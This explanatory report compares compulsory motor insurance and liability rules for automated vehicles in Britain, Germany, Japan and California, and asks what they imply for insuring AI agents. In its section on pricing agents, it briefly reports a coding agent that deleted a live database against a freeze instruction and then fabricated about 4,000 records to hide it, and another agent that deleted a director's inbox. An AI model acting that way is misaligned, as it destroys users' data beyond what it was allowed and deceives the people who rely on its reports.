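# What compulsory insurance for automated vehicles shows about pricing the risk of AI agents

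## How an insurer prices a risk, and what changes when a machine acts

In motor insurance, an insurer takes a payment, the premium, and promises to cover losses from the use of a vehicle. Many countries compel drivers to buy it, so that people hurt on the road receive compensation. Insurers base the premium mainly on facts about the driver, such as their age, their record and where they keep the car.

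Automated vehicles and AI agents now do work whose risk insurers used to price by assessing the people who did it. An automated vehicle drives itself with nobody watching the road. An AI agent is software that receives a goal, makes a plan and takes actions, such as editing files or moving money, with little human oversight. British law requires automated vehicles to be insured and makes a named company responsible for how each one drives. It is an open question whether this arrangement lets insurers calculate a number that measures the vehicle's risk. The same question arises for AI agents, which don't routinely have compulsory insurance or a named company responsible for what they do.

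### The parts of a premium

An insurer has to price a policy for the coming year before it knows what the claims will cost, so it starts from an estimate. *Basic Ratemaking* (Werner and Modlin, 2016), a textbook for trainee actuaries, builds that estimate from exposure, frequency and severity. Exposure is the amount of activity that could produce a loss. One unit of exposure is a house insured for one year in home insurance, or a hundred dollars of payroll in US insurance for workplace injuries. Frequency is the number of claims divided by the exposure, and severity is the average cost of a claim. Multiplying frequency by severity gives the pure premium, which is the expected loss per unit of exposure.

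In an illustrative example with round numbers, an insurer measures exposure in miles. A driver covers 12,000 miles a year, drivers of this kind make one claim per million miles, and the average claim costs $30,000.

Expected claims per year: 12,000 ÷ 1,000,000 = 0.012

Pure premium: 0.012 × $30,000 = $360 a year, or three cents a mile

The $360 is an average across the group. In a given year, about 99 in 100 drivers will cost the insurer nothing, and the rest will cost $30,000 on average.

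It also covers only losses. Werner and Modlin add the expenses of settling claims and of selling and running the policy, plus a profit that pays for the capital an insurer holds in case claims exceed premiums. Actuaries call these additions the loading. If the loading is a quarter of the premium, the driver in the example pays $360 ÷ 0.75, or $480.

Part of the loading is a margin for bad years, and its size depends on how much total claims can vary. An insurer with 1,000 such drivers expects 12 claims a year. If the claims are independent, the typical deviation is roughly the square root of 12, about 3.5 claims, or 29% of the expected total. With 100,000 drivers, the insurer expects 1,200 claims and a typical deviation of about 35, or 3%. A large pool of independent drivers therefore needs only a small margin on each policy.

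The rate is a forecast, so past claims matter only as far as they help predict future ones. Actuaries adjust past claims for inflation and for changes in the law and the mix of customers. They also divide customers into classes, because a single average price would make safer customers subsidize riskier ones.

Underwriting is deciding whether to accept a risk, and at what premium and on what conditions. An insurer might turn away anyone with two convictions for driving under the influence. Astill (1959), in *Compulsory Automobile Insurance in Europe*, reported that British insurers of the time started from the power of the engine, the use of the car and the address of its garage. They charged more, or made the driver bear the first part of any loss, for inexperience, driving convictions or a bad claims record. They paid particular attention to how often the driver had claimed.

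### Why the law compels drivers to insure

Denmark was the first to make motor insurance compulsory, in 1918, followed by Massachusetts in 1927 and Britain in 1930. Astill traces the British law to complaints from judges and the public that injured people could not collect damages from motorists who had neither money nor insurance. Cohen and Dehejia (2003) explain in *The Effect of Automobile Insurance and Accident Liability Laws on Traffic Fatalities* that a person with few assets has little to lose in a lawsuit and may sensibly choose to drive uninsured. In their account, compulsory insurance secures some compensation for the victim and makes the driver bear, through the premium, part of the cost that driving imposes on other people.

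In Britain, *Part VI Third-Party Liabilities* of the Road Traffic Act 1988 makes it an offence to use a motor vehicle on a road or other public place without a suitable insurance policy. The policy must cover liability for death, injury and damage to other people's property.

Requiring drivers to hold a policy did not ensure that injured people were paid. In the early 1930s some insurers refused claims because the car was in poor mechanical condition or carried more passengers than the policy allowed. In 1934 Parliament stopped insurers from using a list of such restrictions against injured people. The insurer had to pay, and could then reclaim the money from its customer. In 1946 the industry set up the Motor Insurers' Bureau to pay people injured by uninsured drivers, funded by a levy on insurers in proportion to their motor premiums. Astill reports that insurers' rights to reclaim money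 from customers who had broken policy conditions were worth little in practice, so all policyholders bore the cost through their premiums. British insurers' liability for automated vehicles also requires them to pay first and argue afterwards about who should bear the loss.

### Moral hazard and adverse selection

Insurance weakens the reason to prevent a loss, because somebody else will pay for it. Economists call this moral hazard. Cohen and Dehejia found evidence of it among drivers, even though careless drivers risk injury as well as money. They used data from the 50 US states and the District of Columbia for 1970 to 1998. Because states with many uninsured drivers differ in other ways from states with few, they studied changes in the share of uninsured drivers that followed new compulsory insurance laws. Traffic deaths rose as more drivers became insured. They also found that laws limiting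 drivers' liability to be sued raised deaths by about 6%.

The finding depends on the assumption that the insurance laws affected deaths only by changing who had insurance. An earlier study that Cohen and Dehejia cite also found no significant effect on deaths. The finding is still good reason to doubt that compulsory cover by itself makes roads safer.

*Testing for Adverse Selection in Insurance Markets* (Cohen and Siegelman, 2009) defines adverse selection as buyers choosing cover using information about their own risk that the insurer lacks. Suppose half of an insurer's customers have expected losses of $200 a year and half have $520, and the insurer cannot tell them apart. If it charges everyone the average of $360, the safer customers overpay and may buy less cover or leave. If they leave, the average loss among the remaining customers rises towards $520.

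Studies find the predicted pattern, riskier people holding more cover, in only some insurance markets. Cohen and Siegelman argue that this variation is to be expected, because private information is valuable in some markets and useless in others. In *Asymmetric Information and Learning* (2005), Cohen found that new motor insurance customers who chose more cover had more accidents, but only among those with enough years of driving experience. This fits the idea that drivers learn how risky they are by driving. A compulsory minimum limits the problem, since safe drivers cannot leave the pool altogether unless they stop driving.

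### Automated vehicles and AI agents

Under Britain's *Automated Vehicles Act 2024*, a vehicle travels autonomously when equipment controls its motion and no one is monitoring the vehicle or its surroundings in order to intervene immediately. The hardware and software that drive the vehicle are called the automated driving system, or ADS. Driver assistance is different, even when the car steers and brakes for long stretches. NHTSA, the US road-safety regulator, says the more advanced assistance systems control both steering and speed but need a driver who stays fully engaged.

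The distinction between driver assistance and automated driving determines who is responsible for a crash. With driver assistance, the driver remains responsible throughout, according to the Department for Transport's *Automated Vehicles Act 2024 Explanatory Notes* (2024). With an authorised automated vehicle, responsibility for the driving passes to a company, the authorised self-driving entity. Some cars will switch between the two in a single journey, with an ADS driving on the motorway and a person driving afterwards, so an insurer needs to know which of them drove each mile. A typical loss from an automated vehicle would be a cyclist's broken leg after a driverless taxi turns across the cyclist's path.

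*Underwriting the Agent Economy* (Trout, Koyejo and colleagues, 2026) defines AI agents in a way insurers could use, as systems built on large language models that take general instructions in ordinary language, form plans and carry out consequential actions with limited or no human oversight. This definition excludes chatbots that only answer questions. Li's *The New Liability Surface of AI Agents* gives a mundane example of a loss, in which an agent working for an insurance claims adjuster misreads a shared inbox and sends a legally binding settlement offer to the wrong claimant.

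### What changes when software does the work

Ordinary motor pricing relies on many similar drivers who crash independently of one another, a reasonable idea of how much they drive, and risk that changes slowly. Insurers have managed even when these conditions are not fully met. Cohen and Siegelman point out that policyholders know their speed and mileage and the insurer generally does not. But errors about individuals matter less when the group is large and next year's drivers resemble last year's.

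A fleet of automated vehicles gives the insurer better information about mileage, because the operator can log every trip, but it weakens the other conditions. A thousand cars running the same ADS are close to a thousand copies of one driver. Each car's record is therefore evidence about all the others, which helps the insurer, but a single software fault can cause claims across the fleet. The square-root arithmetic for independent drivers then understates the losses in bad years. A software update can also replace the driver of every car overnight, whereas people's driving habits shift over years. Last year's claims may then come from a driver that is no longer on the road, and the insurer must decide how much weight, or credibility, to give the new version's short record.

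The two standard problems also move from the driver to the company that develops the ADS. A passenger cannot make the system drive more carefully, but the developer can, by testing it longer or keeping it off difficult roads, so the moral hazard that matters is the developer's. The developer also knows how the system performed in its own tests, which gives it the kind of advantage over an insurer that an experienced driver has.

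All the conditions are weaker for agents that do office work. These agents are not very similar to one another. Trout and colleagues contrast a start-up's coding agent, which might destroy a codebase, with a voice agent that might give a bank's customers harmful financial advice. Even two voice agents with the same job can carry very different risks if only one has strong filters on its output and a person checking its work.

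AI agents have no equivalent of a car's mileage. An insurer could count tasks, hours, messages or the customer's revenue, and each would give a different claim frequency. Trout and colleagues favour charging by usage, which tends to jump once a company moves from a trial to everyday operation. From 2023 to 2025, their index of incidents involving advanced AI roughly doubled each year, while their index of usage grew by about 350% a year. Incidents per unit of use therefore fell by about 80% over the period, although risk would have appeared to rise sharply to anyone counting incidents alone. Trout and colleagues warn that the data are too noisy for strong conclusions.

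Severity depends heavily on what the agent has permission to access. A coding agent from the software company Replit deleted a live database after it was told to freeze all changes, then fabricated about 4,000 records to cover the deletion. Deleting a test copy would have cost almost nothing.

The hardest part of pricing AI agents is how quickly they change. Trout and colleagues report that the length of task a coding agent can finish unaided doubles roughly every four months. At that pace it grows eightfold during a one-year policy, and customers will give agents bigger jobs as it does. They conclude that insurers cannot rely on past claims alone and must test agents directly. The lead author works for an AI insurance company, which stands to gain if insurers accept that conclusion, but the problem with old data follows from the growth rate. Li adds that agents can behave differently on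 repeated runs and often leave little record of what they did. After an agent called OpenClaw deleted the inbox of a director at Meta, it was hard to reconstruct what it had done and why. Insurers that cannot establish the cause of a loss will struggle to estimate how often similar losses will occur.

### Paying victims, measuring risk and changing behaviour

A premium can do one of these things without doing the others. The levy that funds the Motor Insurers' Bureau pays victims, but each insurer's share depends on the size of its business, not on how dangerously any particular uninsured motorist drives. Compulsory insurance in the United States got compensation to more victims but, on Cohen and Dehejia's evidence, made drivers less careful.

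To measure risk, a premium has to rise and fall with expected loss. Estimating that loss requires data on claims and exposure, and a driver or agent stable enough that dividing claims by exposure gives a meaningful rate. Even then, IRMI's *The Evolution of Commercial Insurance Pricing* notes that when insurers price business customers individually, the final premium reflects market conditions as well as the risk. A low premium may therefore mean that the machine is safe, or only that the insurer wants the business.

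To change behaviour, the price must also reach someone who can reduce the risk, and must fall when they do. Malpractice insurance for US anaesthetists came close to meeting both conditions. Insurers and the profession pooled claims, worked out safer practices and cut premiums by 15 to 25% for doctors who adopted them. Trout and colleagues report that the death rate among patients fell tenfold between the 1970s and the 1990s, to about one in 100,000, and that the project is widely regarded as a major cause. However, equipment and training could have improved over the same years for other reasons. Unlike an anaesthetist, who can change how they work, the owner of an automated car cannot rewrite its software, so a premium charged to the owner will affect the software only if the company that wrote it ends up bearing the cost.

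## Deciding who pays when an automated vehicle crashes

The company that wrote a car's driving software bears the cost of a crash only if the law or a contract requires it to. In Britain, the *Automated and Electric Vehicles Act 2018* determines which insurer pays the people who are hurt, while the *Automated Vehicles Act 2024* determines which company is responsible to the government for how the vehicle drives. The insurer pays the victim first, and whether that company eventually pays depends on a claim that the insurer may not bring.

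### One crash under the 2018 Act

Suppose a car is driving itself in slow motorway traffic while its owner sits in the driving seat answering emails. The automated driving system brakes too late and the car hits a van. The van driver's injuries are worth £40,000 in damages and the van needs £15,000 of repairs. The owner's broken wrist is worth £10,000 in damages. Her car needs £20,000 of repairs, and the crash has destroyed her £1,500 laptop. The figures are invented.

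Under section 2 of the 2018 Act, the insurer is liable for the damage when an insured automated vehicle causes an accident while driving itself. The van driver only has to prove that the car at least partly caused the accident, not that anyone was careless or that the software was faulty. In a letter to an MP, Browne (2024), then a transport minister, used the term "first-instance liability" for this duty to pay first.

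The owner can claim too. Ordinary compulsory insurance pays drivers nothing for their own injuries when they crash through their own mistakes, but section 2 covers damage suffered by "an insured person or any other person". As Browne explained, someone in the driving seat of a car that is driving itself will usually count as a victim, even if they bought only the minimum cover.

Under the section, the insurer does not have to pay for the automated vehicle itself, for goods it was carrying for payment, or for property in the custody or control of the insured person. The owner would therefore need wider cover for her car and laptop. The insurer owes £55,000 to the van driver and £10,000 to the owner, £65,000 in all. Its liability for property damage in any one accident is capped at the limit for ordinary compulsory motor insurance, currently £1.2 million. Liability for death and injury has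 no cap.

Under section 3, a victim who was partly to blame receives less. If the van's brake lights were broken and a court put a quarter of the blame on the van driver, his £55,000 would fall to £41,250, and the insurer's total payout to £51,250. The court divides the blame by treating the car's behaviour as though it were the insurer's fault. The owner loses her entire claim if the accident was wholly due to her negligence in letting the car start driving itself when that was inappropriate, for example in fog that the system could not handle.

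Section 4 covers software. A policy may exclude or limit the owner's own claim if the accident was the direct result of software alterations that the policy prohibits and that she made or knew about. The same applies if it was the direct result of her failure to install an update that she knew, or ought to have known, was safety-critical, meaning that the car was unsafe to use without it. The insurer cannot use either exclusion against the van driver. It must pay him in full and can then reclaim the money from the owner, as far as the policy provides. The Act copies the 1934 rule here, and the right to reclaim may again be worth little, since few private owners could repay damages for a serious injury.

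Under section 5, once a judgment, an arbitration award or an enforceable agreement has fixed what the insurer owes, anyone else who was liable to the victim becomes liable to the insurer to the same extent. This is called recovery, or subrogation. The insurer can therefore sue the car's manufacturer successfully only if the van driver could have. If the insurer recovers more than it paid him, it must give him the difference.

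Under section 2 of the Act, the owner of an uninsured automated vehicle is liable only if the owner is a public body or Crown service that the law exempts from insuring. The Department for Transport's *Developing the Automated Vehicles Regulatory Framework* (2025) reported that the government was working with the Motor Insurers' Bureau on a way to compensate people hit by other uninsured automated vehicles.

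The outcome also depends on whether the owner had taken the wheel. The same policy must cover both human and automated driving, so the van driver claims from the same insurer in either case. But if the owner was driving, she gets nothing for her wrist from a standard policy, pays the excess (the first part of the loss) and may lose her no-claims discount. The insurer also can no longer argue that the software was at fault. A few seconds' difference in when the system disengaged can therefore move the whole cost from one party to another, so insurers want a record of when it happened.

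### The company that answers for the driving

Under the 2018 Act, a vehicle counts as automated if the Secretary of State for Transport puts it on a list. The 2024 Act will replace the list with authorisation. A vehicle qualifies if it can travel autonomously, safely and legally using a particular feature in particular places and circumstances. A car might qualify for motorways in dry weather but not for village roads in snow. The safety standard must be set so that authorised vehicles are at least as safe as careful and competent human drivers.

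Every authorised vehicle must have an authorised self-driving entity. *Automated passenger service permits* (2026), government guidance for local authorities, says this will probably be the company that developed the driving system or manufactured the vehicle. The company has general responsibility for making sure the vehicle keeps meeting the test for authorisation, and a public register lists it. If the vehicle commits a traffic infraction or stops meeting the test, the Secretary of State can restrict, suspend or withdraw the authorisation without the company's agreement.

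A vehicle with nobody on board able to take over also needs a licensed no-user-in-charge operator, a company with general responsibility for detecting and responding to problems during a journey, such as a driverless taxi getting stuck across a junction. One company may hold both roles. If different companies hold them, a single crash can involve the developer that wrote the software, the operator that supervised the trip and the insurer that pays for the injuries.

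Under the Act, the user-in-charge is a person who sits in position to take control of the vehicle but is not controlling it. If the car runs a red light while driving itself, the user-in-charge commits no offence. This immunity ends if the car has signalled the person to take over and the time allowed has run out. It does not cover unpaid tolls, a car left illegally parked, or use of the car outside the authorised places after deliberate tampering. For other purposes the user-in-charge still counts as the driver, so the duty to insure remains. In a criminal trial, anyone who relies on the immunity must prove that they were the user-in-charge at the time.

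These rules concern criminal offences. In the motorway example, the owner's insurer still has to meet the compensation claim, as the 2018 Act requires, even though the regulator would look to the self-driving entity for an explanation. The insurer has paid the £51,250 but cannot change or withdraw the software, and the regulator, which can take a system off the road, owes the insurer nothing. The two Acts connect the insurer to the self-driving entity only by letting the insurer try to recover what it paid. Being on the register does not by itself make a company liable to the insurer, which must still show that the company would have been liable to the victim under the ordinary law of negligence or defective products.

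A valid claim is worthless if the company liable for it cannot pay. Ministers must therefore set requirements designed to ensure, as far as is reasonably practicable, that self-driving entities are of good repute, in good financial standing and capable of doing their job. The same tests apply to licensed operators. The Act sets no minimum sum for financial standing. The Department for Transport suggested in its 2025 call for evidence that suitable insurance could form part of the assessment of financial standing, and asked what premiums manufacturers already pay for product recall cover. If regulators adopt the idea, a developer will need a policy separate from the vehicle's motor policy, and a second insurer will have to assess how risky the company is.

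### What Britain has tried so far

No vehicle has yet been authorised under the 2024 Act. The government cannot authorise one until Parliament approves a statement of safety principles, and it plans to bring the full scheme into force in the second half of 2027. The older list was also empty in May 2026, according to the government's page *Self-driving vehicles listed for use in Great Britain* (2022). Section 2 covers only vehicles on that list, so no victim can claim under it until the government adds one.

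Vehicles can join the list before 2027 through a pilot scheme. The Department for Transport's *Self-driving vehicle pilot scheme* (2026) requires an applicant to show that its vehicles can drive safely without a person monitoring them, and to produce a motor policy that covers section 2 liability and specifies the use and duration of the pilot. Because self-driving entities and licensed operators do not exist yet, the passenger permit holder and its partners take on duties that those companies will later have, including software updates and maintenance.

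Companies have been able to apply for these permits since 15 May 2026, according to *Automated passenger services permitting in London* (Connick, 2026), a letter from the Department for Transport to the London Assembly. Uber and the British developer Wayve instead used the older private hire licensing system to begin carrying paying passengers in London in September 2026, with approval for up to 15 vehicles for a year (London Assembly, *Transport Committee responds to TfL approval of supervised robocab service in London*, 2026). At that point no operator in London had completed even the first stage of the permit process for driverless services. *Why London's first robotaxi still has a driver in the seat* (Popa, 2026) reported that each car carries a licensed driver who must be ready to intervene and remains legally responsible throughout. If one of these cars hit a cyclist, it would lead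 to an ordinary motor claim about a human driver.

Privately owned cars could get onto the list another way. Some manufacturers sell automated lane keeping systems, which control a car on motorways for long stretches and have their own international approval standard. The Vehicle Certification Agency's *Automated Lane Keeping Systems (ALKS) and Listing of Self-Driving Vehicles* explains that a car with such a system should qualify if its approval covers the United Kingdom, subject to a review of each case. A manufacturer that adds the feature to cars already on the road through a software update must explain how it will tell owners to inform their insurers, because the update would give those insurers section 2 liability.

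Britain therefore offers evidence about how such a regime is designed and negotiated, but none yet about its outcomes. Nobody yet knows whether victims will be paid faster, how often insurers will recover their money, or what the cover will cost. Insurers want data for pricing as well as for settling claims, while manufacturers generally accept sharing data to establish liability but want the amount kept proportionate. The government expects operators to insure fleets but has not decided who must insure a privately owned car that needs no user-in-charge. The owner may keep that duty. During the 2025 consultation on passenger permits, a managing director told Insurance Times that it was impossible to consider fully how the insurance would work until detailed legislation was in place.

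### Germany

German law makes the vehicle's keeper liable. The keeper is the person or company that runs the vehicle for its own purposes and pays its expenses, and is often but not always the owner. Under section 7 of the Road Traffic Act, the keeper must compensate people for death, injury and property damage caused by the vehicle's operation, even if nobody was careless. The only general defence to this strict liability is force majeure, an extraordinary outside event. The keeper must buy liability insurance, and the victim can claim directly from the insurer.

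The van driver in the motorway example would be in much the same position as in Britain, since he would not need to prove a fault in the software. The owner would be worse off, because section 8 excludes people who were engaged in operating the vehicle when it crashed, which normally includes the person in the driving seat. She would need separate accident cover or a claim against the manufacturer.

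In Germany, section 12 caps strict liability for an ordinary crash at €5 million for all deaths and injuries together and €1 million for property damage. The caps double to €10 million and €2 million when an automated driving function caused the damage. To recover more, a victim must prove fault.

In 2021 Germany added rules for vehicles that drive without anyone at the wheel in approved areas. They require a technical supervisor, a person who can switch off the system from outside the vehicle or approve a manoeuvre it proposes. The keeper's liability insurance must also cover the supervisor. The manufacturer's duties include assessing risks and showing that the vehicle is secure against hacking. Unlike Britain's self-driving entity, the supervisor watches over journeys and does not answer for the design of the software.

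The keeper and its insurer have the clearest reason to collect risk data because they pay for every crash, regardless of blame. A fleet keeper can compare its vehicles and see its premium rise after a bad year, while a private keeper learns very little from one car. The manufacturer also has reason to collect data, both to keep its approval and to defend itself against recovery claims.

German insurers have priced keepers' liability for more than a century, so this design has a longer record than any rule written for software, but its record with automated driving is short. In 2022 Mercedes-Benz began selling a system that drove in motorway traffic jams but needed a driver ready to take over. No commercial service of any size has yet operated under the rules for driverless vehicles. The London Assembly Transport Committee's *Who's driving the future of autonomous transport in London?* (2026)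 found in October 2026 that no fully autonomous passenger service had yet launched in Europe.

### Japan

Japan also places liability first on the party that benefits from the vehicle. Article 3 of its 1955 Act on Securing Compensation for Automobile Accidents applies to whoever puts a car into use for their own benefit, usually its owner or the business that runs it. English translations often call this party the operator, though it needs no licence and need not supervise the journey. The operator is liable for deaths and injuries unless it proves that it and the driver took due care, that the victim or a third party was at fault, and that the vehicle had no structural defect or malfunction.

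The third condition matters most for software. In a British recovery claim, the insurer must prove that the driving system was faulty. Article 3 instead puts the burden on the operator, which must prove that nothing was wrong with the system to escape liability. Few operators could prove that about software they did not write, so the victim is very likely to be paid.

Compulsory insurance backs this liability, but it covers only injury and death. It pays up to ¥30 million for a death and ¥40 million for the most severe disabilities. Most motorists also buy voluntary insurance for larger claims and property damage. Article 3 protects only "others", so an operator injured in their own car cannot claim under it. Without personal accident cover, the owner in the motorway example would have to seek compensation from the manufacturer.

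In 2018 an expert group at Japan's transport ministry considered whether automated driving required new rules on who pays for crashes. One option was to make manufacturers pay into the compulsory insurance scheme in advance, and another was to make the providers of driving systems strictly liable. The group instead recommended keeping the operator liable and finding ways to ensure that insurers could, in practice, recover their payouts from manufacturers.

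The pricing rules weaken insurers' interest in data. Compulsory premiums must cover costs without a profit, and all insurers charge the same rates, so an insurer that learned which driving system was safest could not use that knowledge to win compulsory business. Insurers selling voluntary cover compete on price, so they have more to gain from the data. The operator also has reason to keep records, since it carries the burden of proof.

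Japan has used its regime for automated driving only on a small scale. Honda leased 100 cars, starting in 2021, with a system that drives the car in traffic jams. In 2023 the town of Eiheiji began running slow carts on a former railway line under a new permit for driverless operation. A service of that size can show whether the permit and the insurance work together, but it produces far too few injuries for an insurer to estimate how often such vehicles hurt people.

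### California

Section 38750 of California's Vehicle Code requires a manufacturer to show that it can pay $5 million in claims before it tests automated vehicles on public roads. It can do so with insurance, a surety bond or proof of self-insurance, which it must keep in place when the vehicles move to general use. A surety bond is a financial firm's promise to pay if the manufacturer doesn't, after which the firm recovers the money from the manufacturer. A self-insured manufacturer shows that it has enough resources to pay claims itself. Businesses that carry passengers must also meet separate insurance requirements.

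The $5 million rule ensures that money is available to pay a claim, but it does not give the victim a claim. The van driver would have to establish liability under ordinary negligence or product liability law, or negotiate a settlement. No insurer would owe him money just because the car was driving itself. He might still be paid quickly, because a company whose name is on the car and whose permit depends on the state's confidence has good reason to settle.

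The required $5 million of cover does not vary with the amount of driving. It amounts to $500,000 a vehicle for a company with ten cars and $5,000 a vehicle for one with a thousand. It also does not rise after a bad year or fall after a good one, so it cannot measure risk. A private insurer that supplies the cover may set a premium that reflects risk, but a company that self-insures pays no premium.

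This arrangement gives the manufacturer the strongest reason to collect risk data. The manufacturer pays for crashes, owns the vehicles' logs and can rewrite the software. It has less reason to share what it learns, and if it insures itself, no underwriter will ask for the data.

California has far more experience of driverless vehicles than the other three. Waymo, the driverless taxi company owned by Google's parent Alphabet, has sold rides with nobody at the wheel in San Francisco since 2023. But the four regimes are awkward to use as evidence, because California lets companies bear their own losses without buying insurance, and no insurer has yet had to perform the detailed duties that Britain has written.

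### Getting the money back from the manufacturer

The British design relies on motor insurers to recover the cost of bad software from the company that made it. The main objection is that recovery will often cost more than it brings in. To recover the money, the insurer must prove why the car caused the crash, while paying the van driver requires only proof that it did.

The Department for Transport expects insurers to rely on negligence and on the Consumer Protection Act 1987, which makes the producer of a defective product liable without proof of carelessness. Under the Act, a product is defective if it is less safe than people generally are entitled to expect. The insurer would have to show that late braking in this traffic fell below that standard, which may require an expert who has access to the sensor records and knows something about how the system was trained. The manufacturer could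 answer that no human driver would have stopped in time, or that nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific knowledge of the time. The Act excludes damage to business property, so the insurer would have to prove negligence to recover the cost of the van.

An insurer with even odds of recovering the full £51,250 should spend no more than about £25,600 trying, and less if it might have to pay the other side's legal costs if it loses. A dispute over driving software could easily cost more. The insurer would then not pursue the claim and would spread the loss across its customers' premiums, while the developer would pay nothing for the crash.

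Insurers do not have to fight each crash separately, because copies of the same software tend to fail in the same way. If a braking fault causes 200 similar crashes, insurers can reuse the evidence from the first claim for the rest, so £200,000 of expert work costs £1,000 a claim. A large insurer and a manufacturer could also agree in advance to split certain kinds of claim by formula, as motor insurers have sometimes done among themselves. The threat of a test case would give the manufacturer a reason to agree.

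Lawmakers can reduce the burden of proof too. The European Union's new product liability directive, which covers products sold after 9 December 2026, expressly treats software as a product. It lets courts order a manufacturer to disclose evidence, and lets them presume a defect when technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult. An insurer that has taken over a victim's claim can use these rules. They will help insurers in Germany but do not apply in Britain.

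The reply is strongest for big fleets and repeated faults. For a driverless taxi company that develops its own software, recovery hardly matters, because the company buys the motor policy and its premium can rise directly with its losses. The objection still largely holds for privately owned cars and for one-off crashes with no obvious pattern. The insurer of a privately owned car can still charge more for models whose software often causes crashes, as it already does for models that are expensive to repair. But owners would pay that surcharge, and it would affect the developer only if buyers noticed it and chose another car.

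## Recording and sharing what the vehicle did

An insurer has to know who or what was driving before it can settle a claim correctly or recover the money. After an ordinary crash, it asks its customer. But the owner in the motorway example was answering emails when her car hit the van, so she may have little idea what happened, and a driverless taxi on its way to collect a passenger has nobody on board. The best evidence is in the vehicle's own records, which the manufacturer or operator usually controls.

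Whether the vehicle was driving itself decides if the claim falls under the 2018 Act or the ordinary rules for human drivers, as the Department for Transport explained in its December 2025 call for evidence. In the motorway example, a record showing that the owner was driving would cut the insurer's bill from £65,000 to £55,000, because she could not claim for her wrist injury, but it would also rule out blaming the software.

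The van driver also needs the record. In its March 2026 response to the call for evidence, the Association of Personal Injury Lawyers pointed out that injured people have to prove their case but have no way to establish whether a car was driving itself. Without the record, the van driver could face an owner who denies that she was driving and an insurer that cannot tell whether she was.

### What the vehicle would record

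The simplest record is a time-stamp, a short line of text showing when something happened. The department expects automated vehicles to write one when the system starts or stops driving, when a person brakes, accelerates or steers while the system is driving, when an emergency manoeuvre begins or ends, and when the vehicle detects a collision.

After a collision or another safety-critical event, the vehicle would also keep time-series data (repeated measurements over a period). These are likely to include what the sensors detected, how the vehicle moved, and how much acceleration, braking and steering the driving system requested.

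Many cars already carry a third kind of record, the event data recorder, which stores basic measurements from a short period around a crash.

| Record | When the vehicle keeps it | Likely contents | What it helps an insurer establish |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time-stamps | Throughout automated driving | System on or off, human intervention, emergency manoeuvre, collision | Whether the system or a person was driving |
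| Time-series data | After a safety-critical event | Sensor data, vehicle movement, the system's requests to brake, steer and accelerate | Why the system drove as it did |
| Event data recorder | Just before, during and after a crash | Speed, acceleration, braking, airbag deployment | How the car moved in the crash |

Suppose the car in the motorway example began an emergency manoeuvre 1.1 seconds before it hit the van, and the owner looked up and pressed the brake 0.7 seconds later. An event data recorder would show hard braking in the last second. The time-stamps would show that the system braked before the owner did. Neither would show why the system braked so late. The time-series data might show that the sensors failed to detect the van, or that they detected it in time and the software triggered the brakes too late. An insurer trying to recover its £65,000 needs to know which of these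 happened.

A vehicle can keep these fuller data only if something triggers it to. In *Automated Vehicles* (2024), the Association of British Insurers (ABI) objected to a suggestion that the firing of safety restraints such as airbags should be the trigger. A car can knock over a cyclist without firing an airbag. It can also cause a crash without touching anyone, for example by ignoring a temporary road sign and forcing other drivers to swerve into each other. The ABI therefore wants vehicles to record near misses too, and to keep data from at least 30 seconds before an accident to 15 seconds after it. Sudden braking without an impact might indicate a near miss, but insurers and developers would still have to agree on a definition.

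### The United Nations rules

Most British technical standards for cars come from regulations negotiated at the United Nations Economic Commission for Europe (UNECE). Its Regulation 157, which covers automated lane keeping, already requires a data storage system for automated driving. UNECE has been drafting guidelines on data storage for automated driving in general, which will be the basis for the storage requirements in a new regulation on automated driving systems.

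That regulation was still a draft when the department described it in December 2025. The draft required each time-stamp to include a location. The guidelines did not say how long anyone must keep the data. Negotiators were also working on rules that would make manufacturers send regular safety reports to the authority that approves their vehicles, which in Britain is the Vehicle Certification Agency. Those reports would go to a regulator, not to insurers, as American crash reports do under the Standing General Order.

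The UN work could therefore give insurers a common data format without giving them access to the data. The department accepted that Britain might need extra requirements, depending on how the negotiations ended.

### Recommendations 73 and 74

The Law Commission of England and Wales and the Scottish Law Commission, the public bodies that recommend changes to the law, proposed those extra requirements. Their joint 2022 report on automated vehicles, which followed a four-year review, dealt with storage and disclosure separately.

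In Recommendation 73, the Law Commissions said the authority that authorises vehicles should require companies to collect and keep the data needed for insurance claims. At a minimum, they wanted a record of the date, time and location whenever the system was switched on or off, detected a collision or issued a transition demand, which is the car's request for the person in the driving seat to take over. The department's list of likely UN time-stamps omits transition demands, although a dispute about a late handover could depend on when the car made the request.

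The Law Commissions proposed keeping the data for 39 months. An injured person usually has three years to bring a claim, and the other three months allow time to find the data and respond. The government is considering making the 39-month period compulsory, though the ABI asked for 40 months.

Even 40 months would be too short for some cases. In England and Wales the three-year limit for a child's claim starts at 18, so a cyclist hit at the age of eight can sue until 21, nearly ten years after a 39-month record has expired. The injury lawyers want companies to preserve the data from any collision until all legal proceedings about it are over. Insurers have a similar problem because they can't start a recovery claim until a judgment or agreement fixes what they owe. If the van driver sued after 36 months and won after 54, his insurer would start its recovery claim 15 months after the manufacturer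 could have deleted the data.

Recommendation 74 would require whoever controls the data to disclose it to insurers where this is necessary to decide claims fairly and accurately. Parliament did not put that duty in the 2024 Act, which instead lets ministers include data-sharing requirements when they authorise vehicles and license operators. The government accepts the recommendation but has promised only to consider making disclosure compulsory "where necessary".

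### The dispute over disclosure

Manufacturers generally accept sharing data to establish liability, but insurers do not want to depend on manufacturers' goodwill. *Automated vehicles* (2025), a commentary by the law firm Clyde & Co, predicted that insurers' access to data could be among the most controversial subjects in the call for evidence.

Thatcham Research, the motor insurers' research centre, pressed for access to post-collision data while the 2024 Act was being prepared, according to Bodyshop Magazine's *Thatcham Research supports automated vehicles consultation*. Yousif Al-Ani, an engineer there, told Insurance Times (2026) that insurers "may" get the data under the legislation but nobody has to provide it. Al-Ani said handling claims under the present arrangements is "not going to work". An insurer might have to approach each operator separately, find that the operator had already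 deleted the data, or receive a file that only the operator's engineers could read. The International Underwriting Association, which represents insurers in the London market, also wants a legal requirement to share the data, so that victims do not depend on commercial agreements.

The ABI has set out what such a requirement should contain. Insurers would get a minimum set of data by the day after they asked for it, free and in a standard format that needs no expert to interpret. The company would keep a copy in the cloud in case the crash destroyed the one in the car. It would also have to release the data without waiting for the customer's permission, because the person in the driving seat may be dead, badly injured, uninsured or in dispute with the insurer.

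The department expects insurers, customers and the companies holding the data to agree to share it without a legal duty, perhaps through conditions in the insurance policy. A policy condition could secure the customer's consent but could not oblige the manufacturer to share data, because the manufacturer is not a party to the policy.

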